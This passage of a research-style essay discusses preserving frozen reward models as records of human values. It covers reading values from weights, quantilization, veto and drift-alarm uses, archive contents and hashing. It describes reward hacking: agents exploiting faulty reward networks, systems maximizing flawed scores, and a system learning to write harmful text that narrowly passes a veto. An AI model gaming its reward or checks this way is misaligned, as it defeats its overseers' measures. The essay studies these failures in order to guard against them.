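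Language models already share many ordinary human preferences and predict those choices well without a constitution, so a test on them would prove little. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgments. GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 66% of new ones with a constitution derived from 65 comparisons. With 324 comparisons, the match was 34% without a constitution and 61% with one. The principles must have carried information about the choices, since the model's own preferences pointed the other way, but they left about a third of the choices unexplained.

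The method can also tell groups of raters apart. In PRISM, a dataset with raters from many countries, the constitutions for people born in one region favoured concise responses, while those for people born in another often favoured more detail. Each group's constitution explained that group's choices better than the other group's constitution did, though the groups were too small to test this on new choices.

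Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle can match the choices even if no rater applied it, and that several different constitutions may fit equally well. In PRISM, the principle of choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.7% of the choices to which it applied. Hardly anyone would claim to value excessive length, so the raters probably wanted something else that the longer responses tended to have.

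*What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva and colleagues, also starts from annotated data. Wojtowicz and colleagues call its approach bottom-up because it finds features in a dataset and then labels them, whereas their own method starts with reasons that a language model proposes.

If the raters' comparisons are lost, a later reader could have the frozen reward model choose between many new pairs of responses, then look for principles that explain its choices. This would not require access to the network's internal states. But the principles would reflect whatever the reward model inherited from its base model as well as what the raters valued.

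### What would count as a successful reading

Anyone who claims to read values from the weights should at least be able to predict scores they haven't seen. For example, someone who claims that the model rewards courtesy should be able to rank new letters by courtesy and predict which will score higher, more accurately than a simple rule based on length. The reversed AlpacaEval choices are a good template for such a test, because no one can pass it using only general knowledge of what people like.

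The reader can't distinguish courtesy from something that usually accompanies it by prediction alone, so they also have to intervene. They could weaken the supposed courtesy feature inside the network and check that scores fall by about the predicted amount for courteous letters and stay the same for recipes. Rewriting the letters to be less courteous should have a similar effect. If weakening the feature changes the scores but rewriting the letters does not, the feature is probably mislabeled.

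Methods with different weaknesses should then give the same answer. Two of Nadaf's tests on Skywork seem to disagree. In the test of concept directions, agreement raised the score more than any other concept did. In a test with written examples, the same model strongly penalized sycophancy. The results may be compatible, because agreeing with someone is not always flattery and the second test used only two pairs of texts. But readers who each saw only one of the tests would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model rewards sycophancy.

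The best test would use a reward model whose raters followed a known rule. Someone who doesn't know the rule would try to recover it from the weights, and others could check the answer. Findeis and colleagues ran a test like this on datasets. They made up 30 comparisons from three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the constitutions recovered from them often came close to the original rules. For weights, Nadaf proposes deliberately leaving one quality out of a reward model's training and seeing whether the library detects the gap, but has not yet run the experiment.

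A reading that passed all these tests would still only describe the model, and the raters might not have shared the model's preferences. For example, reward models give low scores to terms for minorities. A feature for such terms could predict new scores, respond to editing as expected and turn up with every method. Although that reading would be correct, it would be wrong to attribute the preference to the raters. Connecting the model's preferences to the raters' values requires evidence from outside the weights, such as the raters' comparisons or their own explanations.

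### Waiting for better tools

One reason to store the weights anyway is that later researchers may understand them better. The file doesn't change, so researchers can apply each new method to it, and most of the methods described here are only a few years old. Nadaf points out that reward models are also easier to study than language models in some ways. They produce one number instead of a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and comparisons provide ready-made pairs for patching.

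There is a limit that no tool can overcome. Call the raters' judgments J, the weights W, and whatever a tool calculates from the weights T. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another by their mutual information, written I, and a basic theorem gives

I(J; T) ≤ I(J; W)

A calculation on the weights can reveal only what the weights contain about the raters' judgments. If two sets of judgments would have produced exactly the same weights, nobody can tell from the weights which set the raters made.

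Nobody will ever recover a rater's reason from the single entry about the resignation letters. But kindness and brevity lead to different choices when the kinder letter is the longer one. If the comparisons included enough such cases, the raters' common reason could have left a trace in the weights, even though no entry mentions it. Today's tools may miss such traces, and better ones might find them. If the two qualities always went together in the comparisons, the raters' choices never distinguished them, and any preference the model has between them comes from the base model or from chance.

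Better tools may also misdescribe what the raters valued. In SARM, SAFER and Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model puts the findings into words, and future methods will probably rely even more on AI systems to do this. A system trained on the values of 2070 may describe a feature as "respectful" because the texts that activate it seem respectful by the standards of that time, though the raters might have called them cold or servile. This matters because the archive is supposed to help people notice whether AI has changed their values. Descriptions written before the freeze and checked by the raters would at least use the words as the raters understood them.

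## What could the stored weights be used for, and what must be kept with them?

A later institution could use a frozen reward model's scores even if nobody can interpret its weights. It might use the scores as an AI system's objective, block outputs that score very low, compare the scores with what later people prefer, or show them to a historian as evidence. The weights would have to meet very different requirements for each use.

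| Use | What the scores have to get right | What an error costs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective to maximize | Every response or plan the system can find | Whatever damage the system does while raising the wrong score | Perhaps nobody until the damage is done, because the score keeps rising |
| Veto on very low scores | Which outputs the raters would have found far worse than an ordinary one | A good answer blocked or a bad one let through | Whoever asked, if the system reports the block; a bad answer gives no signal |
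| Alarm | The usual choice in familiar cases, averaged over many | A needless inquiry, or a change that nobody looks into | Investigators who have the original comparisons |
| Evidence for a human reader | More than guessing would, with a known error rate | A mistaken conclusion about the past | Other readers with other sources |

### An objective after the feedback stops

Maximizing a fixed score tends to exploit its errors, but in one small experiment a learned reward did replace feedback that had ended. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) tried to explain how people keep the values they learned as children once their caregivers are no longer there to praise them. They simulated an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. The agent lost 0.045 points for each step forward. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached the square,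 then left after 6,000 episodes.

After the caregiver left, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent soon stopped going to the square, because moving now brought only penalties. A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train a separate network that predicted the reward for each action. This network then supplied the rewards, and the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

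The learned reward also helped in new surroundings. The researchers moved agents trained with one obstacle to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the reward network did better than those with frozen behaviour, and about as well as those that still had a caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent only when a second agent reached the square, which required the first to move a boulder out of the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left. The comparison with frozen behaviour is a reason to store a reward model as well as a chatbot trained on it, because a later system can learn from the reward in situations that the chatbot's training did not cover.

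The method failed when the researchers trained the reward network on only a twelfth of the data. The agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty network rewarded.

The successful runs had advantages that a frozen reward model lacks. The caregiver followed one simple rule and gave exact numerical rewards, so with enough data the network predicted them almost perfectly. Human comparisons are noisy, and reward models fit them far less closely. The caregiver's values also never changed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when more feedback is no longer worth the effort. A developer who freezes a reward model because AI may soon influence the raters has to stop collecting feedback before that happens, whether or not the model is ready.

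### Using a score without maximizing it

Quantilization uses a score to choose better actions while limiting the harm that errors in the score can do. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. The method starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The system ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top share, q. To apply this to a frozen reward model, someone could have a language model from the raters' period write 100 responses and then choose at random among the ten that the reward model scores highest (q = 0.1).

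Choosing at random from the top fraction q of responses makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If 1 in 100,000 of the language model's responses is disastrous, the rate after choosing from the top 10% is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the reward model gives every disastrous response a perfect score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick will almost certainly be good, but searching hard for the best apple by a faulty standard may leave only bad ones to choose from.

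A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare disasters. Choosing from the top 1% gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, and can raise the rate of disastrous responses to at most 1 in 1,000. A system required only to keep its divergence below 4.6 could give disastrous responses about 46% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the score leaves out some costs but never undervalues anything, and the omitted costs average at most k under the trusted distribution. Then

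expected quality ≥ average score of the top share − k/q

If k is 1 and the top 10% of responses score 20 on average, their expected quality is at least 10. If the top 1% average 25, the guaranteed minimum is only −75, so selecting a smaller share of responses can weaken the guarantee even as the average score rises.

The guarantee no longer holds if the score can also be too low by any amount. The trusted distribution might then be acceptable on average only because some excellent, underrated responses make up for terrible ones, and quantilization could discard the excellent responses and keep the terrible ones. Reward models do underrate some text, including mentions of minorities, so a user of frozen scores can't assume the guarantee applies.

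Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, with human play as the trusted distribution. Systems that maximized the score did badly on all three. One robot, rewarded for leaning forward, leaned until it fell over instead of walking. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation of the human players only on the robot task, when it chose from the top 1%. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied in theory.

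MIRI also notes that quantilizers work poorly when they make repeated choices. Each choice from the top 10% can make an action ten times as likely, so a harmful plan that takes three steps can become a thousand times as likely. Quantilization is therefore better suited to answering one question than to running a power grid as an agent. It also depends entirely on the trusted distribution. If that distribution comes from a language model built in 2070, the model may have dangerous tendencies that the score cannot detect, and quantilization limits only how much more common they become.

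### A veto on very low scores

Vetoing the lowest-scoring 1% of responses is a very mild form of quantilization, with q at 0.99. Each remaining response becomes only about 1% more likely, so the veto hardly selects for errors in the scores. But if developers train the system to get its outputs past the veto, it can learn to write harmful text that scores just high enough to pass.

A veto cannot use one cut-off for raw scores across all prompts, because adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the comparisons between its responses unchanged. The veto could instead compare each response's score with that of a reference answer to the same prompt, such as a polite refusal. If a response scores 4 points below the reference, the model predicts that fewer than 2% of raters would prefer it.

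Reward models may be least informative about very bad text. When Christian and colleagues asked for the best thing, the models' scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. The low scores for minority groups would be particularly harmful in a veto, which might block a useful answer simply for mentioning Black people or Jews. The people affected could expose the error if the system notified them of the block and let them appeal to a person. Few people would notice a harmful answer that passed, so an institution would still need its other safeguards.

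### An alarm when preferences move

When the frozen model is used as an alarm, its scores serve only to measure how far later preferences have moved. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 comparisons that the developer kept out of training, and the model's scores match the original raters' choices on 72% of them. In 2050, an institution shows the same pairs to new raters without telling them the earlier choices, and the scores match the new raters' choices on 62%.

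Chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about four points with samples of this size, so something has probably changed. It might be the raters' care rather than their values. If the new raters had the same preferences as the old ones but answered 45% of the questions at random, agreement would also be about 62%:

0.55 × 72% + 0.45 × 50% ≈ 62%

The institution can test this by having several new raters judge each pair. Random answers would make the raters disagree with each other more often, while a shared change in values would not.

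Investigators should also measure agreement between the frozen model and the new raters by subject. If agreement fell from 72% to 62% across 1,000 comparisons, the drop might be spread evenly, or agreement might still be 72% on 750 of them and have fallen to 32% on the other 250. If those 250 were mostly about whether an assistant should contradict its user, then on that subject the new raters now usually choose the response that the frozen model scores lower, and investigators can look there first for the cause.

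Even if a reversal is clear, investigators can't tell from it alone whether it is corruption or progress. Assistants may have flattered people for 25 years until contradiction came to seem rude, or people may have learned that assistants in the 2020s often contradicted users who were right. Both histories could produce the same 62%, because the figure measures only the distance between two sets of judgments, not how people reached them. To distinguish the two histories, investigators would have to ask the new raters for their reasons and find out what had influenced them.

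*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a cautious institution could make a safe but second-best decision when it is still unclear what its values require. An institution could respond to the alarm in the same way, for example by postponing an irreversible decision while people investigate.

The alarm can also fail to go off, because later raters may agree with the model even when something has gone wrong. If the original raters liked flattery and the model learned this preference, later raters who like it even more might agree with the model 75% of the time. And if an institution rewards its staff or its AI systems for keeping agreement high, they may start choosing raters who agree with the model.

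For these 1,000 pairs, the institution could compare the new choices directly with the old ones, without using the model. It needs the weights when it wants to use new pairs, for example because the old responses have become dated or later AI systems have already seen them. It can also give new pairs to an AI system and check whether the system's choices are moving away from the frozen scores. But new pairs have no original judgments to check the model against.

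### One source among others

Historical research is the least demanding use of the weights, because a historian can combine a weak source with other evidence instead of depending on it. Suppose surveys make it 80% likely that most people in 2024 preferred A to B, and the model is right about such questions 70% of the time. If the model's errors are independent of the surveys' errors, a higher score for A raises the probability to about 90%, and a higher score for B lowers it to about 63%.

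When a historian uses a reward model and surveys as evidence for the same claim, the errors in the two sources may not be independent, because the base model was probably trained on reports of those surveys. The historian would then be counting some of the evidence twice. The mistake can remain in the literature for a long time, but other historians can find it by consulting the surveys, the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the letters people wrote.

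### What belongs in the archive

Every one of these uses requires more than a file of weights.

| What to store | What a later reader needs it for |
|---|---|
| The comparisons, with dates and information about each rater | To check scores against actual judgments, count disagreements, and separate years and groups |
| Every version of the rater guidelines | To know what question the raters were answering |
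| The base model | To find out what training on the comparisons changed |
| The language models that wrote the responses | To provide a trusted distribution for quantilization |
| The tokenizer and prompt format | To give the network text in the form it had in training |
| The code, settings and a description of the hardware | To run the network, or repeat its training |
| Held-out comparisons with their expected scores | To check that the revived model works, and to give the alarm a baseline |
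| Cryptographic hashes, held by several parties | To detect changes to any of these files |

Keeping information about raters conflicts with protecting their privacy. A developer could replace names with codes and store the key separately, or keep the personal details sealed for several decades, as census offices do with individual returns.

The base model should be stored too, even though training has already turned its weights into those of the reward model. Without the original weights, nobody can measure how much training changed them, or train the same base model on reversed choices to see which preferences stay the same. If the developer used LoRA, the stored file may contain only the additions to the base model, and it won't run without that model.

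The tokenizer must be kept with the weights because using the wrong one can go unnoticed. The tokenizer turns text into identification numbers, which are all the network receives. With the wrong tokenizer, the word "love" might reach the network as the number for "gravel", and the network would still return a score. Errors in the prompt format, such as the wrong markers between the question and the answer, can go unnoticed in the same way. Users can detect both mistakes if the archive includes sample texts with their expected scores.

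They also expose changes that an accuracy test misses. To save memory, developers often compress a reward model's weights from 16 bits each to 4. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tried four ways of doing this on eight reward models and found that the compression reversed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the models' decisions on RewardBench. In one model, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, but accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38% because 60 correct decisions became wrong and 59 wrong ones became correct.

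Compression mostly reverses close decisions. If it typically shifts a score gap by σ, the chance that it reverses a gap of size m is roughly

Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 16% when the gap equals σ and 2% when it is twice σ. Small models suffered more because more of their gaps were this narrow. In the smallest one, two of the compression methods also cut accuracy by about five points. If an institution ran such a copy on the alarm's 1,000 comparisons, it might mistake the compression for half of a ten-point change in human values. The archive should therefore keep the weights at their original precision.

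Even identical weights and code can give slightly different scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order partly according to how many requests it processes together (the batch size). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that fixing the batch size isn't enough for exact reproduction, which requires a record of the whole computing environment, including precision settings and software versions. A later reader on different hardware should expect tiny differences, so the archive should specify an acceptable difference from the expected scores.

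### What a hash can and cannot prove

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same checksum. But a custodian who altered the weights could also replace a hash stored beside them. Several independent parties, such as a university, a national library and a newspaper, should therefore hold or publish the hash, so that a forger would have to change all their copies.

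A published hash proves that the file existed by the date of publication. It doesn't prove when the developer trained the model, who the raters were, whether they followed the guidelines, or whether the stored comparisons produced the stored weights. A developer could train ten reward models, discard the nine that made the period look bad, and publish a valid hash of the tenth. Outside witnesses could reduce this risk by watching the training, or by repeating it with the stored code and checking that the scores nearly match.

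A hash cannot repair a damaged file, so the archive needs several copies. The hash also stops matching if somebody converts the weights to a newer file format. The institutions can then use the expected scores to check whether the converted model still behaves like the original, and publish a new hash alongside the old one. They should also publish a new hash, made with a stronger hash function, before advances in computing make the old function easy to defeat.

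### What AI companies have promised to keep

The clearest public promise to keep model weights covers chatbots and similar systems. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models have morally relevant preferences. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

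The commitment doesn't mention reward models, and the rest of its text suggests that Anthropic had other systems in mind. Anthropic promises to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, which would make no sense for a network that returns a single number. One could still argue that a reward model used to train every new chatbot is in significant internal use and is therefore covered. Either way, the commitment doesn't mention keeping raters' comparisons or guidelines.

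Keeping weights is much cheaper than keeping a model available. In January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through its full retirement process, and kept it available to paying users. But Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it isn't committing to do this for every model, because the cost grows with each one it serves. A frozen reward model that people consult once a year could stay in storage between uses.

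OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT that February. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on the company's forum, a developer asked whether OpenAI keeps or deletes the weights of models like GPT-4o after retiring them. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly promised to keep the weights of its retired chatbots or reward models.

Even a promise that covered reward models would be too short if it lasted only as long as the company, because people may need the archive long after that. Without waiting for such a promise, libraries and universities can already copy open reward models such as Skywork and public comparisons such as Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They would still have to ask the developers for any unpublished guidelines and rater information.
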